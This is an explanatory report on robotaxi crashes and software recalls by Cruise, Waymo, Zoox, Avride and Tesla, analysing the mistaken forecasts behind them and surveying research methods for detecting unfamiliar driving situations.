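K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the tracker relies on the measurement. When an object is hidden, there is no measurement, so the estimate is just the prediction, and any error in it can grow.

Suppose the bus is travelling at 8 m/s and starts to brake at 2 m/s². After two seconds, it has moved 12 metres and slowed to 4 m/s. A tracker that assumes the hidden front section has kept its speed will place it 16 metres along, four metres too far ahead. Because the two sections are joined, the front must slow when the rear does, so the car had good evidence about the part it couldn't detect.

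Cruise's description suggests that the software used the front section to predict the rear one, but not the reverse. This works well while both are visible, because the front section leads the bus through a turn and the rear one follows. Here the front section was hidden, and the software's guess about it overrode direct observation of the rear section. The car would probably have braked earlier if it had tracked the rear section as an ordinary vehicle.

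A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault, which affected 300 systems. Cruise updated them all two days after the crash. The company found no other collisions with the same cause and concluded that the update would prevent a repeat. The report doesn't explain how the update worked.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, straight along the centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where a Waymo approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

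According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the fault could occur when the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned well to one side. On a pickup facing backwards, these were presumably its front wheels. They held the pickup at a constant angle, so it never moved into line behind the truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

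A simple motion model shows why the angle matters. If θ is the direction in which a vehicle points and v is its speed, its position after a short time Δt is:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v cos θ × Δt

y(t + Δt) = y(t) + v sin θ × Δt

The model assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it points. This is nearly always a good assumption because wheels roll forwards much more easily than they slide sideways. It also lets software estimate where a vehicle will go from a single observation, before measuring any movement.

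The pickup broke this assumption in two ways. It faced backwards, so its apparent heading was almost opposite to its direction of travel. Software can correct for this by treating the pickup as reversing, which makes v negative. But the pickup was also moving at an angle to its length, and no value of v can correct for that.

Suppose the tow truck was travelling at 10 m/s and the pickup was at an angle of 15 degrees. A model that predicts motion along the pickup's length will forecast a sideways speed of 10 × sin 15°, or 2.6 m/s, towards the centre lane. After two seconds, the forecast places the pickup about five metres to the left, well clear of the Waymo's lane, but the pickup has not moved sideways. Each new measurement corrects the pickup's position, but unless the model changes, the next forecast will again show the pickup leaving the lane.

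A model designed for trailers could make a similar mistake by expecting the pickup to swing into line behind the truck. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, so either explanation could be right. The software is less likely to have predicted that the pickup would drive towards the Waymo, because that prediction should have made the car brake early.

The second collision is evidence that the fault was systematic. If a Waymo had a 10% chance of hitting the pickup, and the two encounters were independent, both cars would hit it only 1% of the time. The calculation would change if other Waymos had passed the pickup safely, but the recall report doesn't mention any. Either way, the two collisions show that cars with the same software can repeat a mistake before engineers can correct it.

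Waymo began installing an update nine days later and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It called the situation exceptionally rare, which probably explains why its earlier driving hadn't exposed the fault, but the two collisions suggest that the risk was high once a car encountered such a pickup.

### A car that stopped in Las Vegas

A robotaxi can also crash because it predicts a danger that doesn't occur. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that when a vehicle crept out of a driveway at a right angle to the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue and enter it.

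In Las Vegas, the robotaxi predicted that the other car would keep moving, so it slowed and steered to the right (Carrier Management, 2025). But the other car stopped to let it pass. If that car was coming from the right, the robotaxi was steering toward space that the car would have cleared had it kept moving.

The probability the software gave to each outcome mattered, as well as which outcome it considered most likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 20 to hard braking. Steering right is safe if the other car continues but causes a collision if it stops, while braking is safe either way. If the software gives the other car a 1% chance of stopping, steering has an expected penalty of 10, so the planner steers. At 30%, the expected penalty is 300, so the planner brakes, even though the software still predicts that the other car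 will most likely continue.

Drivers often creep out of a driveway to get a better view, then wait. The same slow approach can also end with the car pulling out, so a forecast should include both outcomes until the driver commits to one. If the planner can't estimate which is more likely, it should prefer an action that works for both.

Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. The report doesn't explain this threshold, but one likely reason is that a slower car can stop in a shorter distance, which leaves more time to correct a wrong forecast. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and 36 metres from 40 mph.

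Zoox stopped all driverless service after the crash. Two days later it resumed service only in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. This limit removed this particular risk before Zoox had changed the forecast. By 17 April it had installed an update on all 270 recalled vehicles, including test cars with human drivers.

### Cases from 2026

Public information about comparable cases from 2026 is less detailed. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which operates robotaxis in Texas. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says that the investigation began with 21 incidents. According to NHTSA, videos show the company's cars changing lanes into the path of nearby vehicles and failing to slow for traffic ahead. The Next Web reports that one car turned into a van during a lane change and another clipped the open door of a parked pickup.

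Avride replied that other road users' actions had led to many of the incidents, Carrier Management (2026) reports. In August the company recalled 223 systems because the software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, according to NHTSA's recall letter (2026). That description doesn't explain why the cars did this. A car that moves into another's path may have failed to detect it, wrongly expected it to make room, or predicted its movement correctly but chosen a bad path. So it isn't clear that Avride's crashes belong with the three earlier recalls.

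In January, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Like Waymo's simulated comparisons with a reference driver, this one doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached the SUV more slowly.

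In another case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that a Waymo tried to get past a highway patrol car performing a traffic break, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In a traffic break, an officer drives slowly from side to side across the lanes to hold traffic behind the patrol car. A planner that treats slow vehicles as ordinary obstacles may look for a gap to pass through.

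### Which expectations did engineers write?

In the four reconstructed crashes, the car had detected the other road user but made a wrong forecast. The public record is much less clear about where the forecasts came from:

| Crash | Mistaken expectation | Probable origin | Evidence for that origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The object would stay still or follow a lane, depending on its class | Hand-coded | The NTSB describes the rules |
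| Cruise | A hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow | Probably hand-coded | The error involves one specific link between two tracked parts |
| Waymo | The pickup would move differently from how it was moving | Probably learned | Waymo's published forecasting research uses learned models |
| Zoox | A creeping car would enter the lane | Probably learned | The report describes excessive confidence in a forecast |

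Only the first origin is established. The Tempe rules may also have depended on a trained classifier, so an error in the classifier could have triggered the error in the hand-coded rules. Cruise's two-day fix is consistent with a rule change, but engineers could also have adjusted a learned tracker or added a check around it. The expectation that a vehicle will move in the direction it points can come from an equation, but a network can also learn it from recordings, where almost every vehicle moves that way.

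How engineers can correct the fault depends on whether the assumption behind it was programmed or learned. Uber could change its software to keep an object's history, and that change applied to every class of object. If a network has learned that vehicles move where they point, engineers can add examples of towed vehicles, but they have to test whether the network has learned about towing in general or only about pickups at that angle. Useful tests would include a car on a tow rope, a sliding trailer and a lorry reversing round a corner.

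Each company wrote its own recall report, and none of the three reports includes results from such tests, the forecast probabilities before the crash, or the number of similar encounters that ended safely. Waymo's report lists the cause of the defect as "not reported", and Zoox's entry for the cause largely repeats its description of the defect.

The NTSB's evidence is stronger, but it also depended on the company. Uber supplied the data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber and Volvo employees among the group that examined the system. Investigators compared the car's recorded motion with separate data from Volvo's control modules and found that they agreed. That check could confirm how the car moved, but not what Uber's software had predicted.

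## What happened when the road was not in its usual state?

Waymo filed at least six recalls in 2025 and 2026 because its cars mishandled roads in an unusual state. The recalls covered gates and chains across the road, stopped school buses, floods, freeway construction, closed freeway lanes, and junctions where police directed traffic by hand. In most of these cases, the unusual part was where a car could or should go, rather than anything a single road user did. Neither a stored map nor driving behavior learned from recordings was a reliable guide to that.

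As with the earlier recalls, most of the evidence comes from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA. The company tends to leave the cause field blank, but its chronologies often show what the cars had detected.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

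So the car had noticed the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing is a good response to most hazards because it shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact, but in deep water the danger depends mainly on the depth. For a 2,200 kg car whose underside covers 8 square metres, every 10 cm of water above the underside supports 800 kg, so the car floats when the water is about 28 cm above its underside, however slowly it drove in. Slowing gives the car more time to judge the depth, but cameras and lidar mainly record the surface, which can look much the same over 10 cm of water as over 50 cm.

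A learned prior could explain the mistake. Nearly all the wet roads in a set of driving recordings are passable, and the recorded drivers slow down and drive through, so a planner that imitates them would do the same. But engineers could also have written a rule for standing water and set the threshold for stopping too high. The defect affected only faster roads, where a car that stops in its lane could be hit from behind. Waymo has not said publicly which explanation is right.

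On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA treated this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy. The restriction makes a car less likely to encounter deep water but doesn't change what the car does when it reaches the water. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

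### Ramp signs and traffic cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its cars entered closed freeway sections 13 times in spring 2026. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to help its cars better recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane beside them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles then able to use freeways without a driver.

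Waymo said the defect arose because the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, but they can produce the same path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lorry is braking ahead and the next lane is coned off. Staying in lane has a 5% chance of a collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty is 50. Moving over has a penalty of 300 if the next lane is closed and none if it is open.

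If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 300 and the software estimates a 10% chance that the lane is closed, moving over has an expected penalty of 30, and the car crosses the cones. That would be a failure of recognition, because at 90% the expected penalty would be 270 and the car would stay where it is. But if engineers or training had set the penalty at 40, the car would cross the cones even when it was certain that the lane was closed. The two mistakes would look the same from the roadside, and Waymo's "and/or" doesn't specify how many of the seven cars made each one.

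Cones on a freeway stand far enough apart for a car to drive between them into the empty lane behind, so they close the lane only for a driver who treats the row as a barrier. PlanT 2.0, the simulated planner, steered around roadworks when it detected cones but drove straight at the warning sign when they were gone. It had learned part of what the cones mean but attached it to the wrong response.

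An empty lane can also lead a car to speed up. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". He told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started near a point where several lanes merged. A planner that treats an empty freeway lane as open would accelerate there. This is a plausible explanation of Slade's account, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

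Another possible cause is the stored map. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that sudden changes to a road create conflicts between a detailed map and what the sensors detect. Waymo's filing doesn't mention such a conflict, but as part of its remedy, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance, which is consistent with one.

The rest of the remedy was a software update. Waymo improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. It also made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began the update on 16 June and completed it on every driverless vehicle by 29 June. It told NHTSA that the return to freeways began on 25 June, though some accounts say July.

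The 13 incidents fell on only three dates, which suggests that cars with the same software repeated one another's mistakes before anyone could step in. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction is a daily feature of American freeways, and that a service unable to detect cones and closure signs reliably was not ready for those roads. Cones, signs, lorries and lights are positioned differently at each closure, so a fleet can meet closures every night and still come across an arrangement unlike any in its training data.

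### The freeway ban of November 2026

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic with a traffic break. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it there too. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, describes a widely circulated video of the encounter.

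A patrol car weaving across the lanes keeps opening gaps that a planner looking only for free space could move into. To respond correctly, the planner must recognise the weaving as an instruction to everyone behind. Neither Waymo nor the regulator has published what the Waymo car predicted, so it may have missed the instruction, detected the patrol cars late, or recognised the instruction but given it too little weight.

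Waymo's June remedy may not have applied to this case. It included an improved response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but press accounts of the traffic break describe patrol cars on an open freeway, without cones or workers.

On 6 November, Waymo changed where and when its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

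California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The department noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrections for similar ones in May. If Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, the department will review the corrections and decide whether to let the cars back on freeways.

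Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also pointed to its service on city streets, with more than half a million trips a week. It paused passenger trips on freeways in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) as well, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic. Press counts of affected vehicles range from 3,871 to about 4,500. Rivers and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* both draw on the recall documents and give 4,488 vehicles for each recall. The Machine Record found the 3,871 figure in one report, but that figure matches the June recall and probably comes from it.

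The closed-lane filing, as Wilkins quotes it, describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, so its cars stayed off freeways. The company called the two recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology.

### An officer who went out of sight

The second of these recalls followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong give much the same account of it:

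1. Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and an officer signalled the Waymo to stop.
2. The car recognised the signal and stopped.
3. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors.
4. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was hidden. Waymo knew of no other collision caused by this fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company completed an update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

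The car that hit the San Francisco bus in 2023 made nearly the opposite mistake. Cruise's software held on to a guess about the hidden front of the bus after the visible rear had contradicted it, while Waymo's dropped an instruction that nothing had contradicted. A hidden vehicle's position becomes more uncertain by the second, but an order to stop stays in force until someone lifts it. If officers hold a line of traffic for a minute on average, and are equally likely to release it at any moment, the chance that the order still applies after four seconds out of sight is:

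P(still applies) = e^(−4/60) ≈ 94%

A clear junction should lower that figure only a little, because an officer usually waits for the junction to clear before waving the next cars through. At most junctions, however, a car may go if the space ahead is empty and there is no red light. A planner that has learned this rule from ordinary driving would return to it as soon as the officer disappeared. Waymo's reported explanation is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with a missing line of hand-written code.

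### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is unusually specific, and the incident is the best documented wrong prediction among these cases.

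Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of certain priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

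The feature was sensible, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus is a nuisance. But it was safe around school buses only as long as the forecasts seldom triggered it there. When engineers changed the forecasts, they also changed how the car behaved around school buses, which they probably weren't thinking about. Waymo doesn't say whether the new method was a trained network, so the filing shows that a prediction was wrong but not that it came from a learned prior.

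The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, during the rollout, so that car may not have had the update yet.

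The correction stops the car from prioritizing letting other vehicles pass over waiting for a school bus. In describing it, Waymo doesn't mention any change to the forecasting method, so the system may still misjudge what a bus driver intends and rely on a rule to keep the car from moving because of the mistake.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that the company was proud of its record with pedestrians but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

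On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had installed its correction throughout the fleet, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla, like Waymo, has had such cases. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. Opening an evaluation does not establish a defect, and drivers of these cars are supposed to watch the road, so their attention is also part of the cause in any crash.

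Poor visibility makes priors matter more because a camera that detects nothing may be looking at an empty road or may be unable to see. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a stopped vehicle is in the lane ahead. In clear air the camera system misses one such vehicle in 100, and in low sun it misses 70. If it reports nothing, the probability that a vehicle is there is:

Clear air: 0.05 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 0.05%

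Low sun: 0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6%

These invented figures assume no false alarms. When a dazzled camera detects nothing, a system that interprets this as it would in clear air underestimates the danger by a factor of about 70. It would keep its speed without making an explicit error about any object. Lidar and radar can fill part of the gap, but Tesla's driving network relies on cameras, so its cars depend more on detecting when the cameras no longer provide useful information.

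### Why the problems came back

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes after the changes in April, again after the June recall, and again after the restriction of 6 November. They also kept passing school buses after the 2025 correction. One would expect this pattern if each remedy covered little more than the situation that prompted it.

Suppose a car mishandles 50 equally common kinds of lane closure, and each incident leads to a correction for that kind alone. After ten corrections, 40 kinds remain, and the incident rate has fallen by only 20%. If a few kinds are much more common than the rest, the first corrections help far more than later ones. A broader rule, such as treating every row of cones as a wall, would deal with many kinds. But it would also stop the car for cones that a road crew had left along an open lane, and it might trap the car when there was good reason to cross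 the row.

The details of the remedies give this explanation some support. Waymo's operational changes targeted construction zones planned in advance, and its new response to emergency vehicles depended on the car detecting a construction zone. The school-bus correction dealt with a car that waits and then leaves too soon, and would not help a car that failed to detect the stop arm. Waymo found the fault while studying an increase in the number of cars passing stopped buses, which implies that some had done so before the August release, for other reasons.

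The same outcome can therefore come from a different fault, so a correction can work perfectly while incidents continue. The period after the correction was also longer, with about 170 school days before NHTSA opened its query, compared with about 40 between the first known school-bus case and the end of the rollout. If the rate per school day had stayed the same, about 81% of incidents would have happened after the correction. Even if the correction had cut the rate by three quarters, slightly more than half would have. NHTSA's report that most incidents came after the correction shows that the problem persisted, but measuring how much the correction helped would require the number of school buses the cars met in each period.

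A later update can also bring a problem back. In the freeway case, the reported dates fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a failed remedy. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but the incidents behind the November recall start on 1 October. There were 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. At that rate, about 27 would have happened between 25 June and the end of September. The comparison is rough because the incidents come in clusters and earlier ones may have gone unreported. Still, something may have changed around October, possibly a software release, the start of freeway service in Austin in September, or more night-time roadworks on the routes the cars used.

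Closer attention can also raise the count of incidents, and by 2026 regulators, school districts and reporters were all looking for them. Scripps News carried a CNN analysis from June that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, including robotaxis ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo said these were largely isolated incidents and that the great majority of its rides were uneventful. Its low overall crash rate is compatible with both CNN's findings and Waymo's response, since none of the closed-lane incidents involved a crash.

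The freeway record is stronger evidence of narrow remedies than the other record. The three entries on 9 November came only three days after a restriction meant to prevent them, so growth in traffic or a new kind of roadworks is an unlikely explanation. However, the restriction limited where the cars drove, and it may have failed because Waymo's information about closures was incomplete. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the June software had learned what a closed lane is. Waymo kept its cars off freeways altogether from 11 November, which avoids the hazard without anyone having to know the cause.

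### Three ways to fail

A car may fail to perceive an unusual feature of the road, mistake it for something else, or recognise it and still respond wrongly. Better sensors help mainly with the first problem. The table also includes an older fault that Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, in which cars running software from before November 2024 hit gates, chains and similar barriers, without injuring anyone.

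| Case | Type of failure | What is documented | Role of a learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, before November 2024 | Not established | The collisions; Waymo reported no cause | Plausible: the way ahead is usually open |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Recognised but answered wrongly | A new prediction method made cars think they were blocking a priority vehicle | Wrong prediction documented; whether it was learned is not |
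| School buses, after the correction | Not established | Most reported incidents came after the remedy date | Unknown |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Recognised but answered wrongly | The car detected the water, slowed and continued | Plausible: wet roads are usually passable |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not perceived or misclassified | Cars did not recognise the closures and drove past the signs | Plausible: a mapped ramp is usually open |
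| Coned lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Misclassified, answered wrongly or both | Wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone | Plausible: an empty lane is usually open |
| Officer's stop signal, May 2026 | Recognised but answered wrongly | Press accounts of the filing: the car did not keep to the instruction | Plausible: a clear junction usually means go |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Probably misclassified | Cars recognised closed lanes improperly and failed to avoid them | Plausible, as in May |
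| Traffic break, November 2026 | Not established; probably misclassified | The car tried to pass the patrol cars | Plausible: slow vehicles are usually there to be passed |
| Tesla in reduced visibility | Not established; possibly not perceived | Four crashes that led NHTSA to open an evaluation in 2024 | Plausible: no detection usually means an empty road |

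## Can a car tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

Slowing down, stopping or calling remote assistance helps only if the car does it in time, so the car needs a signal that its predictions no longer fit the situation. The probability that most networks output with each answer is not a reliable signal, because it can be high even on input unlike anything in the training data.

### Why a network's confidence is a poor guide

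A network that classifies objects gives each class a score, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the score for class c, and the sum covers every class the network knows. Suppose the network scores a llama 7 as a pedestrian, 3 as a cyclist and 2 as a vehicle. The formula gives a 98% probability that it is a pedestrian. Scores of −3, −7 and −8 would give the same 98%, because only the differences between scores count. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the known classes, even if the llama matches all of them badly.

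A network's confidence can even rise as objects get further from its training data. Suppose a network separates pedestrians from cyclists by one measurement, x, and computes the probability of a cyclist as 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, the network is at most about 88% confident in classifying any of them. It would classify an object with x = 5, far outside that range, as a cyclist with 99.995% confidence.

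Forecasting models have a similar weakness. Guo and Su (2026) note in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that when a model's accuracy collapses in unfamiliar traffic, its predicted paths can still look plausible and its reported uncertainty may not rise.

### Disagreement between models

One alternative is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to planning in a method called robust imitative planning (RIP). It trains an ensemble, a set of models with the same design. Each one starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the same expert driving. Model k then scores a planned path y in a scene x by how likely an expert would be to drive it:

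ln q_k(y | x) = Σ ln N(s_t; μ_t, C_t)

Here s_t is the car's position at step t, and N is a bell curve with centre μ_t and spread C_t, which the model predicts from the scene and the earlier positions. The novelty signal is the variance of this score across the ensemble:

u(y) = Var_k [ln q_k(y | x)]

In a familiar scene, three models might score a path at −4.0, −4.1 and −4.2, a variance of 0.007. In an unfamiliar scene, they might score a path at −3, −9 and −15, a variance of 24. The first model alone would rate the path in the unfamiliar scene as more typical of an expert than the path in the familiar one.

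The variance measures epistemic uncertainty rather than randomness in the world. If half of all drivers turn left at a junction, every well-trained model will give a left turn a probability of about 50%. Nobody knows which way the next driver will go, but the variance stays low because the models' predictions are nearly the same.

To test the signal, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single earlier model, the deep imitative model (DIM), could not detect the coming crashes. They define a detection score as the correlation between uncertainty and infractions, but show the comparison in a graph and give no figure for the correlation in the text. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, so the study is better evidence that disagreement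 can warn of a crash than that a car could act on every warning.

The models in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. Five copies of PlanT 2.0, trained on the same recordings, could all learn to recognise roadworks by their cones, and then all plan to drive at a warning sign that has no cones around it. Running several models also takes more computation. Guo and Su report that an ensemble takes over 10 milliseconds per step, compared with under 0.01 milliseconds for methods that only track forecast errors.

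### CARNOVEL: one town for training, other roads for testing

Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learn from expert driving in one small town. The tests then use turns that aren't right-angled, busy streets, hills and roundabouts, with 10 randomised trials for each route. This table gives the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction:

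| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating (camera) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 8 |
| Its teacher (true object positions) | 3 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| DIM (lidar) | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| RIP (lidar), cautious version | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

Learning by Cheating and DIM had completed almost every route in an earlier CARLA test that used a second town with familiar kinds of road, but they mostly failed on CARNOVEL's roundabouts. The privileged teacher did well in busy traffic but never completed a roundabout, so knowing where everything is did not help it with a road shape it had never driven.

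RIP, which also uses the disagreement to choose a cautious plan, beat DIM in all four settings, though the margins of error overlap in all but the roundabouts, where RIP still failed more than half the trials. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) criticises RIP for not accounting for moving obstacles, and reports better CARNOVEL results with a planner that does.

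### Objects that match no known class

Other detectors look for the unfamiliar object itself. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, describe one for lidar, called LIDO. It converts each lidar point into a list of numbers, its features, and builds a prototype, or typical list, for each known class. Leaving out a rescaling step, it gives each point two scores:

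s₁ = (1 − similarity to nearest prototype) × entropy

s₂ = max(0, 1 − ‖f‖² / r)

The entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the known classes. In the second formula, f is a separate set of features and r is a threshold. Training pushes these features away from zero for known classes, so they should be smaller for an unknown object. The final score is the average of s₁ and s₂.

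If a point has a similarity of 0.4, an entropy of 0.8 and a squared length ‖f‖² of 40% of the threshold, then s₁ is 0.48, s₂ is 0.6 and their average is 0.54. If the network is confidently wrong about the same point, the entropy might fall to 0.05, which lowers s₁ to 0.03. But s₂ stays at 0.6 and keeps the average at about 0.32, so the detector doesn't depend entirely on the network's confidence.

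Few lidar recordings contain suitable test objects. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides recordings of real unexpected objects that researchers placed on roads. Mosco and colleagues consider its scenes simple, so they also inserted synthetic objects into real scans from three public datasets. They report the best results so far on STU and competitive results on their own data. Unknown objects appear in about 40% of the scans in the easier version of that data and 60% in the harder one, far more often than a car would encounter them on a road.

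LIDO is designed to detect unfamiliar geometry. It would probably not flag the pickup that two Waymos hit in Phoenix, because a pickup towed backwards still has the shape of a pickup.

### Forecasts that keep going wrong

That pickup might have revealed itself through a series of wrong forecasts. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on a standard statistical alarm called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

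S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the latest forecast error, f(e_t) is how common such an error is in ordinary driving, and g(e_t) is how common it is in unfamiliar driving. An error that is twice as common in unfamiliar driving adds 0.69 to the total, and one that is half as common subtracts 0.69, though the total never goes below zero. If the threshold is 4, six errors of the first kind in a row will trigger the alarm, but a single one won't.

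However, Guo and Su found that ordinary errors fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode accounted for 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A threshold that suits a quiet motorway would trigger constant alarms in a city centre, so their detector estimates the current mode and adjusts its threshold.

Guo and Su's 2026 detector compares pairs of successive errors with the pattern in ordinary driving, in blocks of 50, and needs no advance description of unfamiliar driving. When set to catch 95% of the shifted cases, it also flagged 24% of ordinary cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured traffic. At the same catch rate, the 2025 detector flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. As the threshold rises, Guo and Su's bound on the delay grows in proportion, while the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially.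 Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile if the car can safely wait longer for a warning.

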